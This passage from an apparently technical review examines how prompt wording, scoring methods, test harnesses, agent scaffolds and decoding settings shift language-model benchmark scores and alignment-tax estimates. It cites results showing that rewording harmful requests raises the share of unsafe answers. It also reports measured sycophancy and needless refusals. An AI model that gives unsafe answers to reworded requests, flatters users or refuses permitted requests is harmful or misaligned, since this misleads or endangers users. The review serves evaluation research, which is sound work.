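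Training a model on varied prompts only partly reduces its sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared several methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a gap of 40 to 57% between the best and worst prompts remained with every method. These percentages are shares of performance, not percentage points. They also come from the word-overlap measure, which penalises correct answers that are worded differently, so better scoring might shrink them. The training also changed the models' sensitivity, which matters more for the alignment tax because two versions of one model can then react quite differently to the same prompt. For a model of 1 billion parameters, the score on the worst template was 0.210 after training on a single wording and 0.363 after training on many wordings, one per batch.

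Even small prompt effects can decide which of several similar models comes first. *The Leaderboard Lottery* simulated leaderboards with data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. When the prompts were redrawn, the reported winner was truly the best model in 0 to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Ranking many models is especially hard because the winner is likely to be one that happened to do well with the chosen prompt. An alignment tax involves only two models, so it avoids this selection effect unless the researchers picked the benchmark or prompt after seeing the results.

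### How much of the effect is crude scoring

Hua and colleagues attribute much of this movement to crude scoring. They compared scoring methods on six benchmarks, using four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all with greedy decoding. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrased templates. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the form of the requested answer.

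The standard deviation fell most for Gemma-2-9B on the science test ARC-Challenge. It was 28 pp under log-probability scoring, where accuracy ranged from 25 to 90%, and 0.5 pp when a judge compared the written answers with the key. It also fell for older models, from 14.1 to 1.8 pp for Llama-2-7B-chat, so the scoring explanation doesn't depend on newer models being more robust.

Seleznyov and colleagues got a different result for log-probability scoring, with a standard deviation across formats of only about 1.5 pp for Gemma 2 9B, against 16 pp for written answers under exact matching. The prompts may explain the disagreement. Seleznyov and colleagues included two solved examples in the same format as the question, which showed where the answer label belonged. Some of the templates that Hua and colleagues used asked for a whole sentence naming the chosen option. A model given such a template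 is unlikely to assign a bare letter a high probability as its next token, so the ranking of the letters may mean very little. Both experiments support the narrower claim that exact matching exaggerates sensitivity, and log-probability scoring can be stable if the prompt suits it.

To check their judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Gemini 2.0 Flash was both the main judge and one of the tested models, but using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave similar results.

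Results were less stable on hard questions. On the factual test SimpleQA, 88% of the sampled questions were either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve, but on GPQA-Diamond only 52% were. With a judge, the average correlation between templates' rankings of the four open models was also lower on GPQA-Diamond, at 0.50 compared with 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. GPQA-Diamond is difficult for models of this size, and many of their answers may be close to guesses.

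The case is convincing for average scores on the easier tests. With either judge, the standard deviation between templates on ARC-Challenge was between 0.4 and 2.0 pp for every model. If a template effect of 1 pp applied independently to the "before" and "after" scores, it would contribute √2 × 1, or 1.4 pp, to the standard uncertainty of an alignment tax. That is tolerable for a tax of 10 pp, but it is almost half of a 3 pp tax. The contribution would be smaller if the template affected both models similarly.

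### Safety requests have no answer key

It isn't clear that these results carry over to harmful requests, where the judge has no answer key. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, prepared four rewordings of each, mostly by machine translation, and gave identical versions to five models at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the tested models, labelled each response as safe or unsafe and checked whether each rewording kept the original intent.

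Averaged over the five models, the rate of unsafe responses was between 8% and 13% for every wording. Of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the standard version, six showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Five were decreases, and one was an increase of 5.9 percentage points. No single rewording produced the most unsafe responses in every model.

Individual models varied more than these averages suggest. The standard deviations below follow from the five published rates for each model.

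| Model | Unsafe in standard wording | Lowest and highest rate | Standard deviation across wordings | Unsafe in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% to 13.5% | 2.7 pp | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3% to 7.0% | 1.0 pp | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8% to 15.1% | 1.9 pp | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5% to 14.9% | 4.1 pp | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8% to 20.0% | 5.6 pp | 25.1% |

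DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe rate of the five models with the standard wording and the second lowest with one of the rewordings. According to the judge, that rewording kept the original intent in only 82% of cases, so part of the drop came from milder requests. This problem hardly arises with multiple-choice questions, where replacing "A)" with "1." can't change what the question means.

More importantly, between 5 and 13% of individual requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other wording. To check whether this was random variation, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard version five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in their text, but no safety label changed for either model, so random variation at temperature 0 can't explain the effect in these two models.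 They did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect.

Judge error is a more serious worry, because five wordings give the judge five chances to label a request unsafe by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, independently each time, the four rewordings would add roughly 3 points of spurious cases. The judge, Claude, agreed well with a human on 185 responses, with a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe answers, but less well with GPT-4o as a second judge. The published figures imply that Claude labelled 21 responses unsafe in a sample of 250, and that GPT-4o agreed on only 14 of them. The effect is probably real, but its size depends partly on the judge.

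The conclusion of Hua and colleagues carries over only partly. In both experiments the averages were steadier than the individual answers, although for some models the safety averages still moved by several points. But crude scoring would have hidden the sensitivity to prompts here instead of exaggerating it. When Zhou and colleagues tried scoring responses by searching for fixed phrases, this method labelled fewer than 1% of them unsafe, and a score that is always close to zero barely changes with the prompt.

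Harmless requests were about as unstable. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 safe prompts from XSTest, and 6 to 18% of them got an answer in the standard version but a refusal in at least one other version. An alignment tax that counts needless refusals therefore also depends on prompt wording. The two sets of requests covered different topics, so their percentages don't show which kind of request is more sensitive to rewording.

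Evidence on other kinds of alignment test is thin. In a five-day project in 2026, trainees in an AI safety programme tested 14 models for honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They applied 26 prompt variations, but to only two or three base prompts per test. On the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more between variations than between repeats of the same prompt. The pattern was less clear for honesty and persuasion. Presenting a question as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, while most other variations did not shift scores in a consistent direction. The project used too few base prompts to show how much a full benchmark score would move.

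### Range, standard deviation and worst case

Some of the disagreement about prompt sensitivity comes from comparing different statistics. The range is the highest score minus the lowest, while the standard deviation describes how far scores typically lie from the average. As researchers try more prompts, the range grows but the standard deviation stabilizes. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations for five prompts, 3.1 for ten and 4.1 for thirty.

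A study that tries 100 prompts will tend to report a larger range of scores than one that tries ten, even if the model is equally sensitive in both. Published results fit this pattern well. With ten formats per task, Seleznyov and colleagues report ranges that are 3.0 to 3.3 times the standard deviation. With about thirty delimiters, the ratio in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* is between 3.9 and 4.9. In that paper, Gemma-2-9B's range of 29 percentage points corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.0 points, which is still large, but quoting 29 points as the uncertainty of a typical score would be misleading.

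Which statistic to use depends on the question. The standard deviation suits an uncertainty budget because it describes how much a score would change if another evaluator picked a different reasonable prompt. The range shows how much a favourable prompt could inflate a model's score. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that a company building one product can pick the best prompt for each model and should compare maximum scores, whereas a developer releasing a general model should report the average.

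The same data can give very different alignment taxes. Suppose a model scores 80, 78 and 70% under three prompts before safety training, and 79, 72 and 62% under the same prompts afterwards. The tax is 1 pp if researchers compare the best scores, 5 pp if they compare the averages and 8 pp if they compare the worst. The prompt-by-prompt taxes are 1, 6 and 8 pp, with a standard deviation of 3.6 pp. The scores themselves have standard deviations of 5.3 pp before training and 8.5 pp after, so part of the prompt effect cancels in the subtraction. An uncertainty budget for the tax should use the 3.6 pp, which researchers can calculate only if they test both models with several of the same prompts.

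For safety, the worst case can matter more than the average, since a person who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request. The worst case can mean the single wording that produces the most unsafe responses, or the share of requests that get an unsafe response in at least one wording. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first figure was 14.9% and the second was 27.8%. The second is closer to what a persistent user could obtain, but it can only rise as researchers add wordings, so interpreting it requires knowing how many wordings they used and of what kind. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, a single wording revealed on average 53% of the requests that were unsafe in any of the five, and three wordings revealed 85%. These percentages apply only to those five wordings, three of which relied on the same translation system, and can't be used to estimate how many requests would fail if every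 possible wording were tried.

### What would settle the dispute

An experiment could separate a model's sensitivity to the prompt from scoring errors by applying several scoring methods to the same models, questions and prompts. It would need one model before and after safety training, at least ten prompts chosen in advance, and repeated runs of each prompt. The researchers would score the same written answers by text matching and with a judge, record log-probabilities separately, and have people grade a sample of answers from every prompt. None of the experiments above did all of this.

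If crude scoring causes most of the variation between prompts, the tax should vary little more between prompts than between repeated runs once a competent judge marks the answers. If the models themselves are sensitive to the prompt, the variation should remain and also appear in the human marks. The questions should include hard ones, because on a benchmark where both models score 98%, almost any prompt would appear to have little effect.

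Safety requests would need more human marking because there is no answer key to check the judge against. The most useful responses to check are those whose label changed between wordings. People should also confirm, without seeing the model's responses, that each rewording makes the same request. If most label changes remained after both checks, better scoring could not remove the sensitivity to wording, and a safety score from a single wording would need a separate uncertainty allowance for it.

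## How far the test software and agent scaffolding move scores

The same model's scores on nominally the same benchmark can differ by more than 20 percentage points between two harnesses. Scaffolds have changed some models' scores by that much and others' hardly at all. The gaps tend to be largest when the software changes the task or scores a different part of the model's output.

### Three ways to score MMLU

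In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, investigated. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the leaderboard ran EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Stanford's HELM harness contained a third implementation of MMLU.

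All three versions put five solved examples before each question, and their prompts differed only in details such as the word "Choices". They differed more in what they scored. In the earlier question about the fastest planet, the correct answer is "B. Mercury". The Berkeley code used log-probability scoring on the letters A, B, C and D. HELM used free-form scoring and accepted only "B". EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "B. Mercury" and "C. Mars". The model in the earlier example, which was more likely to begin with "The" than with any letter, would be right under the Berkeley code and wrong under HELM. Under EleutherAI's harness, the result would also depend on the probability the model gave "Mercury" after "B".

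Hugging Face ran eight models through all three versions, with these accuracies:

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
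| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

For every model, the Berkeley code and HELM gave scores within 2.4 percentage points of each other, despite their different scoring methods. The five examples probably taught the models to begin their answers with a letter, so the two methods usually gave the same result.

Compared with the Berkeley code, whole-answer scoring in EleutherAI's harness lowered LLaMA-65B's MMLU score by 14.8 pp and raised Falcon-7B's by 9.6 pp. The average change over the eight models was only −2.1 pp, but the changes had a standard deviation of 9.5 pp, so the size and direction of the change depended almost entirely on the model. LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 pp under the Berkeley code and trailed it by 3.9 pp under EleutherAI's harness. Chance can't explain this reversal, because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, which gives each score a sampling error of roughly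 0.4 pp.

A plausible reason for the pattern is that the weakest models had not learned to connect a letter with the option beside it. When scored on letters alone, they got close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. They may still have assigned a slightly higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the others, and whole-answer scoring gives credit for that. For strong models, whole-answer scoring may have let the length and wording of the options obscure a choice that was clear from the letter.

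If researchers took the "before" score for LLaMA-65B from Meta's paper and measured the "after" score with the leaderboard's harness, they would report an alignment tax of about 15 pp for an unchanged model.

### Changes between versions of one harness

EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their MMLU code to match the Berkeley version, so the name of the harness alone doesn't identify the test. If the rewrite reproduced the Berkeley result, it raised LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 percentage points. Users on a Hugging Face forum also discussed a fault in how one version of the harness split text into tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage until two code changes fixed it. Even after Hugging Face told one user exactly which version the leaderboard was running, the user got 35.6% for LLaMA-7B, compared with 38.3% on the leaderboard.

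Li and colleagues documented a similar change in their own harness for *SafetyRepro*. They fixed eight faults and compared all 612 scores before and after. The most damaging fault was that the harness shortened prompts over 2,048 tokens by cutting from the end, where the test question was. When a prompt included several long examples, the model never saw the question. The corrected version removes the earliest examples instead.

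With three or five examples, the average score rose by about 1.5 pp, but individual scores moved by up to 51 points. Yi-1.5-9B gained 3.5 pp on average, while Mistral-7B lost 1.0 pp and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.6 pp. The faulty scores had looked plausible enough to keep until a code review found the problem. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a faulty search pattern created a 48 pp gap on a test of factual recall. The error was found only when someone read the raw responses beside their scores.

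One remedy is to run every model with the same code. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gave the major models the same five examples per subject and published every prompt and prediction. It still had to make an exception to the standard prompt for Claude.

The choice of test harness may affect scores less for recent reasoning models on simple tests. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Repeated runs of a single setup varied over the same range. However, GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed real differences of a few points.

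### Forty-eight ways to run a safety test

*SafetyRepro* measured how often such choices change which of two models looks safer. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on 292 to 295 items from each of five benchmarks. They combined four prompt templates, three decoding settings and three example counts (zero, three or five) into 36 free-form configurations. Log-probability scoring doesn't involve sampling, so it added only 12 more, from the four templates and three example counts. Four of the benchmarks therefore have 48 configurations each, and CrowS-Pairs, which allows only log-probability scoring, has 12. This gives 204 scores per model and 612 in total.

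The rank-flip rate (ρ) is the share of configurations that go against the majority verdict on a pair of models. It was highest, at 0.479, for one pair on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Of the 48 configurations, 23 favoured one model, 23 to 25 favoured the other, and any others were ties. Two evaluators who each picked a configuration at random would reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

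Each rate below is for the pair of models with the most reversals in that case. The three models can be ranked in six orders.

| Benchmark | What it tests | All configurations | Free-form only | Log-probability only | Orders reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implicit hate | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 of 6 |
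| XSTest | Needless refusal | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | 3 of 6 |

Switching between free-form and log-probability scoring explains part of the instability on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where model rankings reverse less often if evaluators keep to one method. But free-form scoring alone also produced reversals on all four benchmarks that allow it. On TruthfulQA with log-probability scoring, all 12 configurations ranked the models in the same order.

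On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing a suitable configuration. Averaged over the configurations, Mistral scored 85.1%, Qwen 80.3% and Yi 76.1%. But the configuration moved each model's score by 39 to 43 pp, enough to overturn Mistral's nine-point lead over Yi. One of the six rankings appeared only with sampling at temperature 0.7, the least conventional decoding setting on the list.

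Some of these configurations may have barely tested the models. On both XSTest and ToxiGen, every model's lowest score was 50.5%, which a model would get by giving every item the same label in a test divided almost evenly between two labels. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis without the configurations in which more than 5% of any model's answers were unreadable to the harness, and XSTest still produced all six orders. But that check would not exclude a configuration in which a model always gave the same readable answer.

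On some tests, larger models' scores varied less between configurations. In a smaller experiment with four configurations, the gap between the highest and lowest XSTest scores was 34.6 pp for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.8 pp for the 32-billion-parameter version. For Yi, the gap was 13.9 pp at 9 billion parameters and 2.0 pp at 34 billion. On TruthfulQA, the gap was wider for the larger model in both families, reaching 63.1 pp for Qwen. Two configurations used free-form scoring and two used log-probabilities, so the two methods don't necessarily agree more closely when the model is more capable.

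The paper also attributes 2 to 25% of the variance in free-form scores to the choice of model, depending on the benchmark, and 41 to 54% to interactions between factors. The interaction figure overstates the problem for measuring an alignment tax, because it includes combinations such as a template that works badly with a certain decoding setting. If such a combination affects both models equally, its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

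### One model in three packages

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three public harnesses with the same nominal settings (greedy decoding, no examples in the prompt and 300 items). On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops, a range of 21.7 pp. On BBQ, which EleutherAI's harness did not include, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a gap of 22.7 pp.

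As with MMLU in 2023, the packages scored different things. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of full answers, while Inspect compared the letters A to D. The packages also used different chat templates and drew their own samples of 300 items. With separate samples of that size, the difference between two TruthfulQA scores would have a standard error of about 4 pp, far too small to explain a gap of 21.7 pp. Li and colleagues could not separate the effects of the prompt, the chat template and the scoring, because that would have required rewriting the tasks inside each package. They present the comparison as an illustration from one model, not as a measurement of how much harnesses differ in general.

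The gap also changed direction between benchmarks. HELM's score was 6.0 pp below Inspect's on TruthfulQA but 22.7 pp above it on BBQ, so applying a fixed correction to each package's scores would not make them comparable.

### Scaffolds and lost answer options

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that runs the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. This is unsurprising because a coding scaffold determines which tools the model can use, but it is less obvious that a scaffold should change how biased or truthful a model appears.

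*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested this with 60,112 scored runs of six models. The benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA, a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench, and a test of sycophancy towards a user's stated opinion. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and call simple tools, such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, after which the first may revise it once.
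- Map-reduce has the model split the task into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call, and combine the results.

Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The rate was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic, and both differences were within the 2 pp margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. With map-reduce, it fell 7.3 pp to 68.6% (95% interval for the drop, 6.4 to 8.1 pp).

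Most of the map-reduce workers never received the answer options. A BBQ item might describe an older and a younger job applicant and ask which of them struggled with the software, with "cannot be determined" as one of the options. If a worker receives only the sub-question "Who struggled with the software?", nothing in its prompt indicates that it may decline to choose. Gringras recorded the calls for 150 tasks and found marked options in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. The final call included the options again, but it relied on answers that the workers had written without them.

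A test of this explanation used a new version of the scaffold that gave every worker the options and told it to consider them. On 200 questions each, four of five models regained between 40 and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 Maverick regained nothing. The five models' published counts add up to 854 safe answers out of 1,000 when the models answered directly, 681 under map-reduce, and 784 with the options restored, so the new version recovered 60% of the total loss. Part of this recovery may come from the instruction to consider the options. In a separate control, asking five models to reason at length without splitting the task changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 percentage points, so longer reasoning alone doesn't account for the drop.

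The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Safe when answering directly | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 pp | −0.2 pp | +0.8 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 pp | −1.3 pp | −15.5 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 pp | −3.9 pp | −6.9 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 pp | −3.9 pp | −6.1 pp |
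| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 pp | +0.6 pp | −15.1 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 pp | +3.8 pp | +0.9 pp |

Among the five models with data from all four benchmarks, Llama 4 ranks last when answering directly and second under map-reduce. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points (pp) and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 pp, while the average over the models rose by 0.4 pp.

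Across models, the change in score has a standard deviation of 7.2 pp for map-reduce, 2.9 pp for the critic and 2.1 pp for ReAct. Some of that is sampling noise, but a scaffold with an average effect close to zero can still distort a comparison between two models, especially if they differ by only 3 pp.

A small average effect can also hide opposite effects within one benchmark. On BBQ, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8 to 98.6% on questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, but lowered it from 84.9 to 67.9% on questions that the passage does answer. It was instructed to look for biased answers, which probably led models to abandon conclusions that the passage supported. This fits the results of a follow-up experiment, in which instructing six models to review their answers aggressively for bias lowered every model's BBQ accuracy, by 2 to 22 pp.

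*Safety Under Scaffolding* also reports that the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% is a share of the variation in individual safe-or-unsafe labels, most of which comes from some questions being harder than others. Four average rates of 75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6% produce a share of about that size, so even such a small share is compatible with a 7.3 pp drop in the headline score.

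### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

Lost answer options matter because models give different answers when they have to write their own. Gringras therefore gave five models 220 questions in two versions, one with options and one without. The share of safe or correct answers was as follows:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
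| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

The models looked safer but less capable on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. Measuring safety with open-ended questions and capability with multiple choice would therefore produce the better score for both.

The scoring changed along with the format. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, whereas a judge assessed the open-ended ones, so the table doesn't show how much the models' behaviour changed. A lenient judge could explain some of the gain on the safety tests. The MMLU gap may also come partly from a few questions that make little sense without their options. Leaving out three questions that refer to the options reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 pp when models answered directly.

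The sycophancy gap was 2.9 pp for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 pp for Opus 4.6. Of the five models, GPT-5.2 scored best in the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. Each model answered 70 questions twice per format, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a 30-point difference between two models is hard to attribute to chance.

### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

The test setup also affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a capability benchmark made up of small games whose rules the model must discover by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, scores how efficiently the model solves the games compared with people. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's November 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one.

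The standard and adapted harnesses differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard harness carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapted one.

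OpenAI had raised the issue in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game again. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

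Mixing the two harnesses would also overstate progress. Sol's official score was 7.8%. If the standard harness stayed the same between the two tests, GPT-6 Astra gained 55 points over Sol. Comparing Sol's official score with Astra's adapted one would give a gain of 92 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing its launch claims on the 99.9% figure.

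### Error source or part of the system

OpenAI argues that the adapted harness matches how people use the model. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex run them that way. The comparison with human players supports this argument, since a person remembers what they were thinking one move ago. Epoch AI mentions a similar case in which the developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on an agent test between its own interface and a generic one.

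According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. It also expects a future general intelligence to solve the games through the minimal interface. Epoch AI raises the practical concern that anyone who customises a harness for each model may end up fitting it to the test.

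Both sides have a point, because they are describing different quantities. One is a model's performance through a shared minimal interface, and the other is its performance with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both and labels them separately. Averaging the two scores, 70.3% and 100%, and reporting an error of 15 points would describe neither quantity. The harness becomes a source of error when a claim is about one quantity but the score measures the other, or when nobody says which harness produced the score.

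A shared interface can put models that depend on features it lacks at a disadvantage, and a customised harness can misrepresent the product. A fair comparison depends on whether the settings were already in use and whether the developer chose them before seeing the scores. OpenAI's settings meet only the first condition. They were standard in its products, but the company looked for a fault in the harness because the score seemed too low, and developers have less reason to investigate a score that seems too high.

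Running both models in the same harness avoids the false loss in the LLaMA example, but the measured alignment tax still depends on the harness. Reducing GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from maximum to medium lowered its score from 62.7% to 38.6% in the standard harness, but only from 98.6% to 98.4% in the adapted one, where it was already close to the ceiling. If safety training weakened a model in the same way, researchers would measure a tax of 24.1 percentage points with the standard harness and 0.2 points with the adapted one.

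## How far decoding settings and repeated runs move scores

Repeating a benchmark run with the same settings usually moves the average score by about two percentage points or less, although reasoning models' scores on small tests can vary much more. Changing a setting often has a similarly small effect, but it can move a score by 40 points or more if it stops a model from answering in the required format. Repeated runs show how much scores vary between runs, but they can't reveal a fault that affects every run.

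### What each setting does

A language model computes a raw score z for every possible next token. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. In the earlier planet question, "The" had a probability of 0.40, "B" 0.30, "A" 0.20, and "C" and "D" 0.05 each. At T = 0.5, "The" rises to 0.54, "B" barely changes, at 0.31, "A" falls to 0.14, and "C" and "D" each fall below 0.01. As T approaches zero, the probability of "The" approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

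Before the random pick, top-p removes all but the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With a top-p of 0.9, the model can start its answer with "The", "B" or "A" but not with "C" or "D". Top-k instead keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

Decoding settings can change the average free-form score. Suppose answers beginning with "The" never give an answer letter. Greedy decoding always starts this model's answer with "The", so the model scores zero on this question in every run. At temperature 1, it starts with the right letter 30% of the time, so its average score rises to 0.30 although its knowledge is the same.

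An output length limit cuts a response off after a set number of tokens, so a reasoning model that is still reasoning by then gives no answer. A stop sequence is text that ends the response as soon as the model writes it. A random seed is the number that starts the random choices, and the same seed reproduces the same choices if everything else in the calculation is identical.

### Changed settings and repeated runs

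Averaging more runs reduces the random error that comes from changing the seed, but not the systematic shift that changing the temperature can cause.

Both effects appear in the results of Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, who gave six models two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and one with 5,760. They measured scatter with a prediction interval, the range in which the average of a fresh set of runs should fall. For n runs with average x̄ and standard deviation s, the interval for another n runs is

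x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/n)

The multiplier t is about 2 for thirty runs but 12.7 for two, because two runs give a poor estimate of the scatter. On the larger set, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 55% (interval ±0.5 pp) with default settings and 59% (interval ±0.3 pp) with temperature zero and a fixed seed. The scatter is far too small to explain this 4 pp gap. The other five models' scores changed by about a point or less, so the effect of the settings depended on the model.

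Blackwell and colleagues conclude that three runs at temperature zero are usually enough for an interval one point wide. That interval treats the questions as fixed. Several models got the same score twice on the smaller set, which gives an interval of ±0.0. But a score of 87% on 100 questions still has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points from the choice of questions.

The interval also assumes that the service stays the same. Over 90 runs each on the smaller set, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 83.3% through Microsoft's interface and 84.0% through OpenAI's, a small but statistically significant difference. The paper also lists a score of 87%, with an interval of ±0.0, for what appears to be the same setup on Microsoft's interface, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

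### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

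The order of the additions can depend on the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. On a commercial service, the batch size changes with traffic, and users can't control it. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can swap the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens, and everything the model writes after that can differ. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

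Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same problem in commercial services. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) summarises a test from this work, in which 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different responses that first diverged at around the 103rd token. With batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

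Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models with greedy decoding on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 combinations for the runs in BF16.

| Model | AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench-Easy (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 pp | 1.04 pp | 1.67 pp |
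| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 pp | 1.59 pp | 2.31 pp |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 pp | 0.83 pp | 0.79 pp |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 pp | 0.94 pp | 1.00 pp |

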